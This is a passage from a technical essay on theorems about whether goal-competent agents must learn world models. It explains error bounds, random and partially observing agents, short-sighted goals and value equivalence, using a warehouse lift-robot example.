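
(1/(2(N + 1))) × 1/(1 − 2δ) + δ/(1 − 2δ) × p(1 − p).

Here the first term shrinks as 1/N, but the second doesn't shrink at all. Exactly 299 arrivals and exactly 300 arrivals remain almost equally likely however many attempts there are, so a tolerant standard lets the agent choose wrongly over a fixed share of the range. When the choice is instead between "at most k" and "more than k" arrivals, one of the two is almost certain after many attempts unless k is very close to Np. For the lift robot with δ = 0.1, the exact-count bound is tighter up to about 290 attempts, and Theorem 1's bound is tighter after that. The exact-count bound is therefore an improvement for agents that are very good at goals of moderate depth.

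In their experiments on a random grid with 20 states and 5 actions, Theorem 1's bound exceeded the average observed error by 0.098 at n = 25 and by 0.027 at n = 400, for transitions that passed their test at δ = 0.01. Their own bound was within 0.012 and 0.002 of the observed error at the same values of n. Theorem 1's bound is loose, but the comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of theirs. In their derivation n counts attempts, while in Theorem 1 it counts sub-goals, and there are twice as many sub-goals as attempts.

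### Rare transitions

The theorem limits the absolute error in each probability, so an estimate within the bound can still be zero for an event that sometimes happens. Suppose that one press in a hundred sets off a fire alarm, which then stops by itself. The observer gives the robot the probe goals for the alarm, with ten presses. The chance of no alarm in ten presses is 0.904, so even a perfect robot chooses "at most 0 alarms", and the observer estimates the probability of an alarm as zero.

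A perfect robot first gives a different answer at 69 presses, where the chance of no alarm falls below a half. A robot with δ = 0.5 can keep choosing "at most 0" up to 109 presses, and one with δ = 0.9 up to 238. Up to those depths, a robot that treats the alarm as impossible does as well on these probe goals as the theorem requires. For p = 0.01, the bound also doesn't exclude an estimate of zero until N(1 − δ) exceeds 99. The proof describes this as a sparsity bias, which means that the procedure treats sufficiently small probabilities as 0 and sufficiently large ones as 1.

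Other goals require the robot to know something about the alarm. If somebody tells it to set off the alarm at the next step, it has to press the button, because any other action would give it a failure rate of 1. Pressing shows that the robot's policy connects the button with the alarm, but not whether the robot would act differently if the chance were 0.2. The paper's second theorem, on short-sighted agents, addresses this limitation.

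One use that Richens and colleagues propose for extracted models is checking whether an agent's plans are safe. But the events that matter most to a safety check are often rare, and an agent's choices would reveal their probabilities last. A competent agent could do without learning those probabilities unless its goals were deep enough for them to add up.

### The experiment

The authors tested the procedure on agents that did not satisfy the theorem's assumptions. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. That made getting to a chosen state a real task, since not every policy would manage it. Each agent gathered experience by acting at random for between 500 and 10,000 steps, and the authors trained ten agents at each of eleven amounts of experience. They then ran Algorithm 2 on every agent with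 goal depths from 10 to 600 and compared the recovered probabilities with the true ones. A selection of the average errors:

| Goal depth | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 8,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.075 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.039 | 0.034 |
| 200 | 0.155 | 0.073 | 0.036 | 0.031 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.035 | 0.031 |

At every amount of training and every depth, the agents failed completely (δ = 1) on some of the goals. Theorem 1 gives no guarantee for such agents because its error bound becomes infinite. The recovered models were still fairly accurate, and they improved with training and depth. Each agent's average failure rate across the goals reached a given level at some depth, and the error fell roughly as one over the square root of that depth, the same rate as in the theorem.

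The robot that acts as if the lift came with probability 0.35 fails some goals almost completely but still reveals an accurate model. It chose wrongly on nine of the 168 probe goals, all close to the switching point. Its failure at k = 58 determines its worst-case score but barely changes its average. The procedure uses only the position of the switch, which was off by just nine attempts in 168. The theorem's requirement that the agent do tolerably well on every goal is thus stricter than the procedure needs in practice, at least in an environment this small.

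The table also shows that increasing depth eventually helps little. For agents with 500 steps of experience, going from depth 50 to depth 600 reduces the error from 0.157 to 0.155. The remaining error falls only with more training, roughly halving each time the training quadruples, from 0.155 to 0.072 to 0.035. Estimating a probability by counting produces errors that shrink at this rate. Ten thousand steps spread over 100 combinations of state and action give about 100 observations of each, and estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 observations leaves a typical error of about 0.03, close to the remaining error in the last column.

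Each agent built an explicit model of the environment by counting outcomes over its random steps, and planned with that model whenever it received a goal. For a probe goal, it used its estimate of the transition probability to calculate which of the two runs was more likely, and chose its first action to match. Algorithm 2 had no access to these estimates and recovered them from the agent's actions. The experiment therefore shows that the algorithm can recover a model from an agent's choices when the agent has one and uses it to choose, even if the agent falls short of the theorem's standard. It doesn't test whether an agent trained without a model would acquire one, which is the claim people usually cite the theorem for. Lu and colleagues' comparison of the bounds used the same type of agent, which planned over a table of frequencies from 4,000 random steps.

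Letcher and colleagues used a different method to recover transition probabilities from model-free agents. Their agents learned Q-values, which estimate how much reward will follow from taking a given action in a given state and then carrying on as usual. Q-values for enough different goals constrain where each action leads, so the researchers searched for the transition probabilities that best fitted them. In a small grid of four rooms where moves could send the agent somewhere at random, 20 goals were enough to recover the probabilities almost perfectly, though the agents had never built a model. But this method requires the agent's Q-values and the reward for each goal. According to Theorem 1, choices alone would be enough if the agent were sufficiently competent, but neither experiment tests this on an agent that learned without a model.

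## Random choices and hidden states

Theorem 1 covers agents that always do the same thing in the same situation and always see which state they are in. Many trained agents choose at random among several actions, and robots outside a laboratory rarely observe everything that matters. The theorem would have little bearing on real agents if randomness or incomplete observation let an agent do well while its choices revealed nothing about the environment. Cifuentes extends the theorem to both cases and shows that much simpler probe goals are enough.

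### Agents that choose at random

A robot that chooses at random can hedge. Suppose that it responds to a probe goal by pressing with probability q and waiting otherwise. Its best chance of success is then

q × (chance of few) + (1 − q) × (chance of many).

A robot that always tosses a fair coin succeeds half the time on every probe goal, because the two chances add up to 1. The best possible chance is at most 1, so the robot always has at least half of it, and its failure rate on these goals is at most 0.5. But it would behave the same way if the lift came nine times in ten, so its choices reveal nothing about p. Cifuentes therefore requires δ to be below one half. Theorem 1 could allow any failure rate below 1 because a deterministic robot cannot choose at random. Cifuentes attributes the new limit to the either-or form of the probe goals, which leaves open whether goals of another form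 would avoid it.

When δ is below one half, the robot must favour the better option, meaning choose it more than half the time, if that option is likely enough to succeed. A robot that chooses the better option no more than half the time succeeds no more than half the time. If the better option has a chance F of success, the robot must succeed with probability at least (1 − δ)F, so it must favour that option whenever F is above 1/(2(1 − δ)). For δ = 0.2 the threshold is 0.625. On the ten-press probe goals, the robot must favour waiting at k = 1, where "more than one arrival" has a chance of 0.851, and pressing at k = 3, where "at most three" has a chance of 0.650. At k = 2 the better option has a chance of only 0.617, so the robot may favour either.

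The observer finds the largest k at which the robot is at least as likely to wait as to press, and divides it by the number of attempts, N. Cifuentes proves that the error of this estimate is at most

√(2p(1 − p)L / N) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = log(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)).

The error still shrinks as 1/√N, but L grows without limit as δ approaches one half. For the lift, with 1,000 attempts, the two guarantees are:

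| Failure rate δ | Deterministic policy (Theorem 1) | Random policy (Cifuentes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.014 | 0.019 |
| 0.2 | 0.016 | 0.022 |
| 0.4 | 0.019 | 0.030 |
| 0.49 | 0.020 | 0.044 |
| 0.9 | 0.046 | none |

The guarantee for random policies is still fairly good at δ = 0.49, but it assumes that the observer can read the robot's probabilities. An observer who sees only actions can learn a deterministic robot's choice from a single action. A random robot with δ = 0.49, however, may press only 51 per cent of the time even when pressing is certain to be right, and the observer would have to repeat the same goal about ten thousand times to distinguish that from a fair coin.

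Cifuentes compares the weaker bound to the way randomised algorithms often require less understanding of a problem than deterministic ones. The best-known test for prime numbers, for example, uses random trials and fairly elementary facts about arithmetic. The comparison is loose, because that test almost always gives the right answer, whereas a robot that randomises between two unequal options succeeds less often than it could. The robot can hide what it knows, or manage without that knowledge, only to the extent that the standard for competence permits failure.

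### Goals with only two sequences

The probe goals in the original proof are cumbersome, since each joins 1,024 sequences when there are ten presses. Algorithm 2 uses only two sequences per goal, but its error bounds are weaker. Cifuentes proves that two-sequence goals are enough if the agent is deterministic.

Suppose the observer offers the lift robot a choice between two goals. The robot can press now, after which the lift must arrive on the next press at a shut door, or it can wait now, after which several presses in a row must fail. Each press brings the lift with probability p = 0.3, while three failures in a row have probability 0.343 and four have 0.240. A perfect robot waits when the second goal requires three failures and presses when it requires four. The observer learns that p lies between (1 − p)⁴ and (1 − p)³, so p is between 0.276 and 0.318.

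Longer runs on both sides give a finer answer. The robot switches between r arrivals and s failures where pʳ equals (1 − p)ˢ, that is, where

r/s = log(1 − p) / log p.

A perfect robot would choose 29 arrivals in a row over 100 failures in a row, but would not choose 30. The ratio is then between 0.29 and 0.30, so p is between 0.297 and 0.302. With runs of up to n, the observer knows the ratio to within 1/n. Converting the ratio into a probability multiplies the error by at most 2 log(n + 1), so the error in p is at most of order log n / n.

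This improves the error only for imperfect agents, whose error under the original goals shrinks as 1/√n, since a perfect agent's error was already of order 1/n. Adding one arrival to a run makes it less than a third as likely, so the two options are nearly equal at very few lengths. In the example with 100 failures, a robot with δ = 0.4 may choose wrongly only when the other option is 30 arrivals. Cifuentes proves the 1/n rate for δ below one half, using goals about three times as deep, and suspects that the technique works for any δ.

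The theorem also assumes competence on far fewer goals, because each goal may join at most two sequences, so the number of goals grows only singly exponentially with depth. The lift environment has four combinations of state and action, which form 16 possible sets. Each set can go with any of three time words, giving 48 possible sub-goals and 110,592 sequences of three sub-goals. Those sequences can be paired in about six billion ways, but the number of ways to combine any number of them has more than 33,000 digits.

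The observer needs only a small family of goals under either theorem, so in practice each goal is short enough to write down.

Short goals are worse at revealing rare events. With the original probe goals, a perfect robot's choices revealed the fire alarm only at 69 presses. If the observer instead offers a choice between one alarm and a run of quiet presses, the robot chooses the quiet run until it reaches 459 presses.

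They also involve extremely unlikely outcomes. The lift's chance of failing 100 times in a row is about 3 in 10 quadrillion, and the chance of 30 arrivals in a row is smaller still. Because the failure rate is relative to the best achievable chance of success, the theorem still requires the robot to choose the better of two options that almost certainly won't happen. Nobody could check by trial whether a robot meets that standard, and ordinary training wouldn't teach it to.

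### When the agent cannot see where it is

In a partly hidden environment, the agent receives an observation that depends on the true state and possibly on chance. The lift robot's camera might show the door correctly most of the time and a blank image otherwise. The policy can use only what the robot has observed and done. In Cifuentes's version, the goals still concern the true states, so "the lift arrives" is met when the lift arrives, whether or not the camera shows it.

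Random choice can help an agent that can't see the full state of its environment. Suppose a robot passes two junctions that look identical, and has to turn left at one and right at the other. If it always reacts to the same image in the same way, it never gets through, but if it turns at random, it eventually will.

Cifuentes proves that the bound for random policies holds unchanged in partly hidden environments. In the original proof, the agent takes the most promising step back to state s after each attempt, which it can't do if it doesn't know where it is. The new proof instead uses an agent that picks every action at random and ignores its observations. Because every state is reachable from every other, this agent will, with probability 1, eventually reach s and take action a there as many times as the goal requires. Each time, the environment moves to s′ with probability p. The agent's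 chance of getting a particular pattern of successes therefore equals the best chance any agent that sees the full state could have, so the binomial formula and the rest of the proof still hold.

The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. If we disconnect the lift robot's camera, the theorem still implies that its choices reveal how often the lift comes, provided it has a low failure rate on the probe goals. This seems absurd, since the robot could never see a lift arrive.

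Part of Cifuentes's explanation is that the robot can carry out the plan without seeing anything. After its first action, it can toss a coin at every step and do as well as possible. Only the first action requires knowledge, because the robot has to choose between "few" and "many". With the camera disconnected, it needs some arithmetic and only one fact about the warehouse, the figure 0.3.

It also matters that the goals refer to states the robot cannot identify, because the robot can then succeed without knowing it. The theorem doesn't cover how a blind robot would get the figure 0.3. The robot could never learn it from its own observations, so either a designer put it in or somebody who could see the lift told the robot during training which choices had succeeded.

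If the goals referred to observations instead, the paradox would disappear. The blind robot could be perfect at every such goal without knowing anything about the lift, because its observations never depend on what the button does, and its choices would be the same for any p. Cifuentes leaves open which transitions an observer could recover when the agent sees only part of the state. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, give a partial answer for environments that can be reset, which lets the agent return to the same history repeatedly. They show that an agent that is optimal on a rich enough class of goals must encode a model that predicts its observations. Such a model can be much coarser than a model of the underlying states. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, also works with observations and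 shows that simple either-or bets can leave their probabilities undetermined.

Finally, the goals set no deadline. If speed counted, wandering at random would no longer be the best plan, and Cifuentes suggests that the theorem might then be false. Suppose the only way back to the lift is through a door with a two-key keypad, which opens after ten correct presses in a row and resets after any mistake. A robot that knows the code needs ten presses. A robot that presses at random needs about two thousand on average, but both robots score equally on the probe goals because the second also gets through eventually.

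### How far the probe goals resemble ordinary competence

Richens and colleagues describe the probe goals as "simple either-or navigation tasks". Cifuentes's proof shows that the goals test the ability to compare odds, and that the navigation is unnecessary.

An agent may be excellent at deliveries and very bad at the probe goals, or the reverse. For example, a robot that moves around the warehouse at random would be useless for deliveries, but it would be perfect by the standard of the probe goals if it had a table of transition probabilities and could do the arithmetic.

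This weakens one use that Richens and colleagues make of their theorem. They suggest that if animals had to solve tasks like the probe goals without practice, perhaps because failure meant death, they would have needed a world model. That would help explain the origin of abilities such as planning and imagination without appealing to social life or scarce resources. But an animal rarely has to bet on an exact count of successes with unlimited time for the attempts. Pressure to find food or escape quickly may well favour a world model too, but the theorem doesn't show that it does.

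Ordinary tasks also involve comparing odds. When a robot chooses between an unreliable lift and a slow but dependable ramp, its choice limits what its policy can imply about the lift's reliability. That one choice shows only whether the lift's reliability is above or below a threshold. The probe goals are unusual in being so numerous, with options so finely graded, that the limits converge on a single number.

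### What an agent has to remember

A more common problem than a disconnected camera is that a robot sees its surroundings clearly but does not know how they behave, perhaps because it has just arrived in a building whose lift works differently from the one in the last building. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies agents in this position. The agent knows its goal and sees the current state, but it must work out from experience which of several possible worlds it is in. Its choices can depend on its past only through its memory.

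Suppose a robot must call a lift using a panel with two unmarked buttons. In one building the left button calls the lift, and in another the right button does. If the robot's memory is in the same state when it reaches the panel in either building, it will press the left button with the same probability in both, so it will press the wrong button at least half the time in one of them. If it presses the wrong button less than half the time in both, its memory must differ between the buildings.

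Yamin and colleagues' first theorem makes this precise. It assumes that in both worlds any nearly optimal agent reaches the shared state with at least some minimum probability, that the good actions there are entirely different in the two worlds, and that any other action lowers the agent's value by at least a fixed amount. Value is expected reward, with later rewards counting for less. If the agent's value is close enough to the best possible in every world and for every goal, its memory at the shared state must have different probability distributions in the two worlds.

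The theorem also gives the size of the difference. Suppose the robot always reaches the panel at the fifth step, each step of delay reduces a reward by 1 per cent, pressing the wrong button lowers the reward by 0.5, and the robot falls short of the best possible by at most 0.05. Someone who read its memory at the panel, and knew that the two buildings were equally common, could then identify the building correctly at least 89 per cent of the time.

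The memory has to distinguish worlds only where they require different actions. If the lift came with probability 0.3 in one building and 0.4 in the other, and pressing the same button was best in both, the theorem would not require the robot to remember the difference. As with Wentworth's climate controller, the robot would have reason to store the difference only if it had a wider variety of goals.

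The standard of competence is also strict because it compares the agent with one that knows from the start which world it is in. A robot that reaches the panel with no clue about which building it is in can't come close to that standard in both buildings, so the theorem covers only agents that can easily find out beforehand.

Yamin and colleagues' own experiment falls outside the theorem for this reason. In a small maze, a corridor forks into one arm going up and another going down, and the agent must reach the end of whichever arm its goal names. In half the episodes, the "up" and "down" controls are swapped. Nothing in the corridor reveals this, so no agent can do well enough on its first arrival at the fork to meet the theorem's condition. But an agent can enter an arm, notice that it went the wrong way, and turn back within the 50-step limit.

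The researchers trained each type of agent eight times. Agents with no memory reached the correct end 19 per cent of the time, while agents that kept their last three observations and the actions between them reached it 88 per cent of the time. Two types with a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, reached it 75 and 78 per cent of the time. Memoryless agents that received the missing fact as an input always succeeded.

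Memory clearly helped, but the gap between 19 and 88 per cent exaggerates its importance. An agent with no memory could get 50 per cent by always choosing the same arm. The memoryless agents did worse because conflicting training signals from the two worlds disrupted their learning, and they often lingered at the fork until time ran out. Training problems also affected the recurrent networks, which reached only 78 per cent even when given the missing fact.

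The clearest result came from a simple classifier trained to tell from an agent's internal activity whether the controls were swapped. When the agents first reached the fork, the classifier's accuracy was 48 per cent for every agent, no better than chance. After they had tried an arm and come back, accuracy rose to between 97 and 100 per cent for the agents with memory but was only 50 per cent for those without.

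An agent can know which world it is in without having a model of that world. Yamin and colleagues' second theorem shows when it must also have a model, but needs a much stronger assumption. The theorem uses probe goals whose value depends only on the next state, such as a reward of 1 if the lift is there at the next step. The value of pressing under that goal is the probability that the lift will be there, 0.3. The theorem assumes that the agent's memory is enough to predict such values to within some error, for every action and every goal in the family. The transition probabilities at the agent's current state can then be decoded from its memory with at most about twice that error.

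Since the values are already the probabilities in another form, the assumption contains most of the conclusion, and good behaviour alone doesn't guarantee that the assumption holds. The proof also builds its decoder by looking up the true transition probabilities of a world that produces each memory, so only someone who already knew every world could write it down.

The researchers trained a separate network to predict the agent's next position at the maze's fork from its memory and chosen action. For the better of the two recurrent agents, the predictions were wrong 17 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for a guess that ignored the memory.

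## What short-sighted competence reveals

Theorem 1 gives no guarantee for goals of depth one, because its error bound divides by n − 1. That could be a weakness of the proof, or it could mean that agents concerned only with immediate outcomes need not learn how their environment works. Richens and colleagues address this with a second theorem, about agents that are competent only at goals settled by the next state. It shows that even if such an agent is perfect, its choices cannot be used to bound any transition probability.

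### The theorem and its proof

An agent achieves a short-sighted goal if the environment is in one of the goal's acceptable states at the next step. Theorem 2 states that if an agent is optimal at every such goal, in an environment of the same kind as before, then any bound |p̂ − p| ≤ ε that an observer could derive from its policy has ε = 1. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so this bound holds for any estimate p̂.

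The proof starts from what an optimal short-sighted policy must contain. In state s, with a goal that names the set Y, the agent should take the action that makes Y most likely. A list of the best action for every state and set is therefore enough to run the policy. For the lift robot at a shut door, only two entries matter: press if the goal is to have the lift there, and wait if the goal is to have the door shut.

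Goals may also name an action, but this adds nothing to the list. If the goal is "the lift is there at the next step, and you press then", the robot picks its second action after seeing whether the lift came, so its first action is the same as for "the lift is there".

If every action in a world has the same effects, all choices are equally good, so every possible list is optimal. The probability of moving from s to s′ in such a world can be anything between 0 and 1, so someone who has only the list cannot rule out any value.

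### The result does not depend on ties

This looks like a trick, because the robot's choices fit the imagined world only because no choice there could be wrong. An observer might object that pressing a lift button plainly makes a difference. Nayebi, for example, assumes in a similar theorem that actions affect what happens next in at least one state. If Theorem 2 held only because of exact ties, it would tell us little about real environments.

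It doesn't need them. Take any common distribution q over the next states, and give each action a small deviation from it:

P′(s′ | a) = q(s′) + ε × d(s′, a).

Here d(s′, a) is the real-world probability that action a leads to s′, minus the average of that probability over all actions. For each action, these differences sum to zero over all states, so P′ is a probability distribution as long as q gives every state some probability and ε is small enough. For any set Y, the chance of landing in Y is q(Y) plus ε times the sum of d(s′, a) over the states in Y. Since q(Y) is the same for every action, it doesn't affect which action is best. The invented world therefore has exactly the same best actions as the real one, including any ties, even though q can be almost anything.

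For the lift, pressing succeeds with probability 0.3 and waiting with probability 0, so their deviations from the average are +0.15 and −0.15. With ε = 0.1, a common chance of 0.9 gives a world in which the lift comes with probability 0.915 after pressing and 0.885 after waiting. A common chance of 0.02 gives 0.035 and 0.005. A perfect short-sighted robot behaves identically in both of these worlds, in the real one, and in one where pressing works with probability 0.9 and waiting never works.

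Without ties, the observer can exclude only extreme probabilities. If pressing is strictly more likely than waiting to bring the lift, pressing's chance of doing so can't be exactly 0, and waiting's can't be exactly 1.

### Orderings without magnitudes

The policy still carries information about the world. When the robot presses to bring the lift, the observer learns that pressing is at least as likely as waiting to bring it, but not how likely either is.

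Each possible pair of probabilities is a point in a square, with the chance that the lift comes after pressing on one axis and the chance that it comes after waiting on the other. Before watching the robot, the observer can't rule out any point. The robot's choice eliminates the half of the square in which waiting is better. The remaining triangle still stretches from 0 to 1 along both axes, so neither probability has a bound of its own. Richens and colleagues write that no procedure can "even partially determine" the transition probabilities from a short-sighted policy. That is right for each probability alone, but the robot's choice does rule out half of the possible pairs.

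The orderings can also be richer than a list of winners for each outcome. Suppose a panel has three buttons and there are two lifts, one for passengers and one for goods:

| Button | Passenger lift comes | Goods lift comes | Either comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Middle | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Right | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The middle button is the best choice if either lift will do, though it is not the best for either lift alone. A robot that knew only the best button for each lift would not know this. A robot's choice of the middle button shows that the button's advantage over the left one in calling the goods lift is larger than its disadvantage in calling the passenger lift. With many possible next states, such comparisons can reveal a good deal about the relative sizes of the differences between actions, but not their absolute sizes, because shrinking every difference tenfold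 leaves every choice the same.

Information theory also shows that choices are informative. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) finds that an optimal policy for a single goal reveals n log m bits about the world, where n is the number of states and m the number of actions. This is the number of bits needed to record one of m actions for each state. Any given policy is optimal in only a small share of the possible environments, so learning the policy narrows them down. With 20 states and 5 actions, the policy reveals about 46 bits, which is very little compared with the 1,900 independent probabilities that an unrestricted environment of that size can have.

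A conference poster by Richens and colleagues summarises Theorem 2 by saying that short-sighted agents "do not need to learn world models". This is correct if a world model means an estimate of every transition probability with a useful error bound. But a competent short-sighted agent's behaviour must still be related to how the world works. Like the robot told to set off the fire alarm, the agent must at least connect the right button with the right outcome.

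### How several steps turn orderings into magnitudes

A short-sighted choice compares the chances of the same outcome under different actions. To learn p itself, the observer needs to compare it with a known quantity. The probe goals do this by comparing different outcomes of the same action. The chance that a press brings the lift and the chance that it doesn't add up to 1, so the larger of the two is at least a half.

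The simplest probe goal, with a single press at a shut door, has depth three, and a perfect robot's answer to it shows that p is at most one half. A short-sighted goal can't be built this way because its first action also produces the outcome, so that action can't merely register a bet.

Even goals of depth two can bound the robot's chances of getting the lift. Suppose the robot starts at a shut door and is given the goal "press now and see the lift next, or wait now and see a shut door next". It waits, so the chances of the lift after pressing and after waiting add up to at most 1. Its short-sighted choices have already shown that pressing is at least as good as waiting, so waiting can bring the lift at most half the time. If it had pressed instead, pressing would have to bring the lift at least half the time.

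Repetition then narrows the range. With the exact-count goals of Lu and colleagues, a perfect robot gives these answers:

| Presses | Options compared | Chances at p = 0.3 | What the choice shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no arrival or one | 0.7 and 0.3 | p is at most 1/2 |
| 2 | no arrivals or exactly one | 0.49 and 0.42 | p is at most 1/3 |
| 3 | no arrivals or exactly one | 0.343 and 0.441 | p is at least 1/4 |

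After goals of depth three, five and seven, the observer knows that p is between 0.25 and 0.33. Each answer still shows only which of two quantities is larger, but both depend on p in a known way, so the observer can tell whether p is above or below a known number.

Competence at a goal that takes a long time does not necessarily reveal the transition probabilities. Cifuentes gives the example of five positions in a row, where a step left succeeds with probability p_L, a step right succeeds with probability p_R, and a further step outwards from either end leads back to the middle. The goal is to reach one of the ends and then be in the middle at the very next step. An agent that always goes left succeeds with probability p_L, and one that always goes right succeeds with probability p_R, however long the walk takes. An optimal agent's direction therefore reveals only which probability is larger.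 If the agent has failure rate δ, going left shows only that p_L is at least (1 − δ) times p_R.

The attempts also have to be separate draws. Nayebi describes an environment with a hidden state that is fixed at the start and decides everything the agent will ever observe. Suppose the lift is either dead all day or answers every press all day, and the robot has to bet at dawn on what a series of presses will produce. The only possible records are all failures and all arrivals. The best bets are the same whether a dead day has probability 0.6 or 0.9. In both cases, the best policy is to bet on any set of records that includes "all failures" and against any other, and each bet is strictly better than its alternative. Lengthening the series doesn't help, because a hundred presses on the same day are one draw. In the environments of Theorem 1, every press is a new draw with the same probability,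 so counting arrivals is informative.

An observer can estimate a probability without repeated trials by having the agent compare it with known odds. Nayebi offers the agent a choice between betting on an event and taking a lottery ticket, and varies the ticket's odds. Suppose the tickets win with probability 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and so on up to 0.95. A perfect robot prefers betting on the lift to the first three tickets, but prefers the other seven tickets to that bet, so the observer estimates p as 3/10. With K tickets and a perfect agent, the root-mean-square error is at most 1/(2K), here 0.05. Each choice could concern just one press. This is compatible with Theorem 2, where the observer knows none of the probabilities in advance. Here the ticket's probability is known, so each choice gives a bound on p instead of only an ordering of two unknown probabilities.

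### Short goals, short episodes and heavy discounting

"Myopic" can describe an agent's goals, its training or its preferences about time, and Theorem 2 applies only to myopic goals. Even for goals, usage varies. Nayebi calls a single attempt at a transition "purely myopic", but the agent still has to place its bet, reach the right state and then act. This is the depth-three goal above, which reveals whether p is above or below one half, so Theorem 2 does not cover it.

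The length of a training episode, the stretch of experience between two resets, does not determine how far ahead the trained agent can look. The agents in Richens and colleagues' experiment planned with counts of what followed each action, and those counts would have been the same if their experience had been cut into one-step episodes. An agent could also train in thousand-step episodes and still learn only the best action for each immediate outcome, if its rewards depended only on those outcomes.

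Discounting concerns how much the agent values later success. With a discount factor γ, a reward that arrives t steps later is worth γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. The goals in Richens and colleagues' theorems have no discount, so delay costs nothing. An agent that discounts can still compare deep goals, but its comparisons will be skewed. At the lift, each arrival delays the next press by one step, because the lift has to leave first. A robot with γ = 0.5 therefore leans towards patterns with few arrivals. Over many presses it chooses between "few" and "many" roughly as if the lift came with probability

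0.5 × 0.3 / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.7) ≈ 0.18.

An observer unaware of the discounting would infer 0.18 instead of 0.3. The robot would also fail badly on some of the probe goals by the theorem's standard, which ignores delay. The robot has no reason to prefer either option only at γ = 0, where later success has no value.

Even then, the robot may have learned the figure without its choices revealing it. Suppose the robot has learned Q-values, and its goal pays 1 if the lift is there at the next step. With γ = 0, the value of pressing is exactly 0.3. At larger discount factors the value also includes later rewards, but somebody who can read all the robot's values can separate these out. Letcher and colleagues prove that if there is a goal for arriving at each state, exact values determine every transition probability for all sufficiently small discount factors, including zero. Theorem 2 limits only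 what an observer can infer from a short-sighted agent's choices, so the agent may have learned more than its choices show. But the robot could also make the right choice with the wrong values. If it valued pressing at 0.9 and waiting at 0.2, it would press just as reliably as it would with the correct values of 0.3 and 0.

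## What competence on a narrow set of tasks reveals

An agent that plans many steps ahead may still have only one goal. Suppose the warehouse robot's only job is to carry parcels upstairs in as few steps as possible, on average. The stairs take four steps. Riding the lift takes one, but the robot has to call it first. If each press of the button takes one step and works with probability p, calling the lift takes 1/p steps on average. The robot always takes the stairs. If that is its best choice, then 1/p + 1 is at least 4, so p is at most 1/3.

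The true figure of 0.3 satisfies this inequality, but so does every smaller figure, including zero. The robot would behave the same way without the lift. Watching it climb the stairs a thousand times adds no information, because every trip shows only that the same inequality holds.

### How much one optimal policy reveals

*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* proves that an optimal policy for a single goal reveals n log₂ m bits about an environment with n states and m actions. The proof relies on a symmetry between environments. It starts with an observer who knows only n and m and considers every possible environment equally likely. The goal assigns a reward to each state, and the rewards must not all be equal. The observer then learns which policy collects the most reward. The policy must be deterministic and depend only on the current state, but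 the reward it maximises can be a total over a fixed period, a discounted total or a long-run average.

The proof pairs up environments. If the best policy in one environment presses at a shut door, swapping the effects of pressing and waiting there gives an environment whose best policy waits at a shut door and is otherwise the same. Because every environment can be paired this way, each of the mⁿ possible policies is optimal in an equal share of environments. Ties are too rare to affect the calculation. Learning the optimal policy therefore shrinks the space of possible environments to 1/mⁿ of its size, which gives n log₂ m bits of information about the environment.

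In an environment with two states and two actions, a policy contains two bits of information, one for each state. If the agent is rewarded when the lift is there, and it presses the button when the door is shut, an observer learns that pressing works better than waiting. The observer's estimate of the chance that pressing works then rises from 0.5 to 0.67, and its standard deviation falls from 0.29 to 0.24.

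The amount of information doesn't depend on the reward or on how far ahead the agent plans, whether two steps or a thousand. Each additional goal adds at most n log₂ m bits, which is about a fortieth of a bit per probability in the environment with 1,900 independent probabilities. An observer who wants to estimate a particular probability needs many goals whose best actions depend on it, such as the probe goals.

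The figure also holds only if the observer sees the whole policy, including its actions in states the agent never visits. Somebody who watches the robot take the stairs doesn't learn what it would do at the lift door. An observer who already knows what lift buttons are for learns less than the formula implies, because the proof requires the observer to start by treating all actions alike. The paper leaves open how much a nearly optimal policy reveals.

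### Planning perfectly with a wrong model

An agent that does plan with a model can also get a narrow job exactly right when the model is wrong. Planning programs usually work with a value function, which gives the total reward that the agent can expect from each state. They calculate it by repeating a step called a Bellman update, which sets the value of a state to

expected immediate reward + γ × average value of the next state.

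A Bellman update depends on the transition probabilities only through the average value of the next state, so two models that differ only in those probabilities are interchangeable for that update if they give the same average. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Grimm, Barreto and colleagues call two models value equivalent, with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions, if they produce the same Bellman updates for all of them.

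Suppose the warehouse has a passenger lift and a goods lift that share one call button. A press brings the passenger lift with probability 0.3 and the goods lift with probability 0.2. Either lift can take a parcel upstairs in one step, and the robot receives a reward of 1 on arrival, discounted by γ = 0.9 for each step of delay. The robot's model has the wrong probabilities:

| | Passenger lift comes | Goods lift comes | Neither comes | Value of calling a lift with a parcel | Value of calling a lift with a pallet |
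|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real warehouse | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| Robot's model | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0 |

With a parcel, only the 0.5 chance that some lift comes matters, and the robot's model has that chance right. Calling a lift is worth more than the 0.73 from taking the four-step stairs, so the robot calls one, which is also the best choice in the real warehouse. A pallet fits only in the goods lift, and the alternative is a ten-step ramp worth 0.39. The robot's model implies that the goods lift never comes, so the robot pushes every pallet up the ramp.

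The parcels determine the sum of the two probabilities but not the probability for each lift. A robot that carried a hundred kinds of parcel, all of which fitted in either lift, would need to know no more than a robot that carried one kind. Grimm and colleagues prove that a function adds no constraint if it is a weighted sum of functions already in the set. Linearly independent functions do add constraints, and if there are n states, n such functions and enough policies to cover every action leave only the true model. In the example, one more function is enough. If the robot valued calling a lift with a pallet at exactly 0.59, its model would have to contain the true probabilities, 0.3 and 0.2. An observer who saw only that the robot chose the lift over the ramp, and who knew that the two probabilities added up to 0.5, would learn that the goods lift comes at least about one time in ten.

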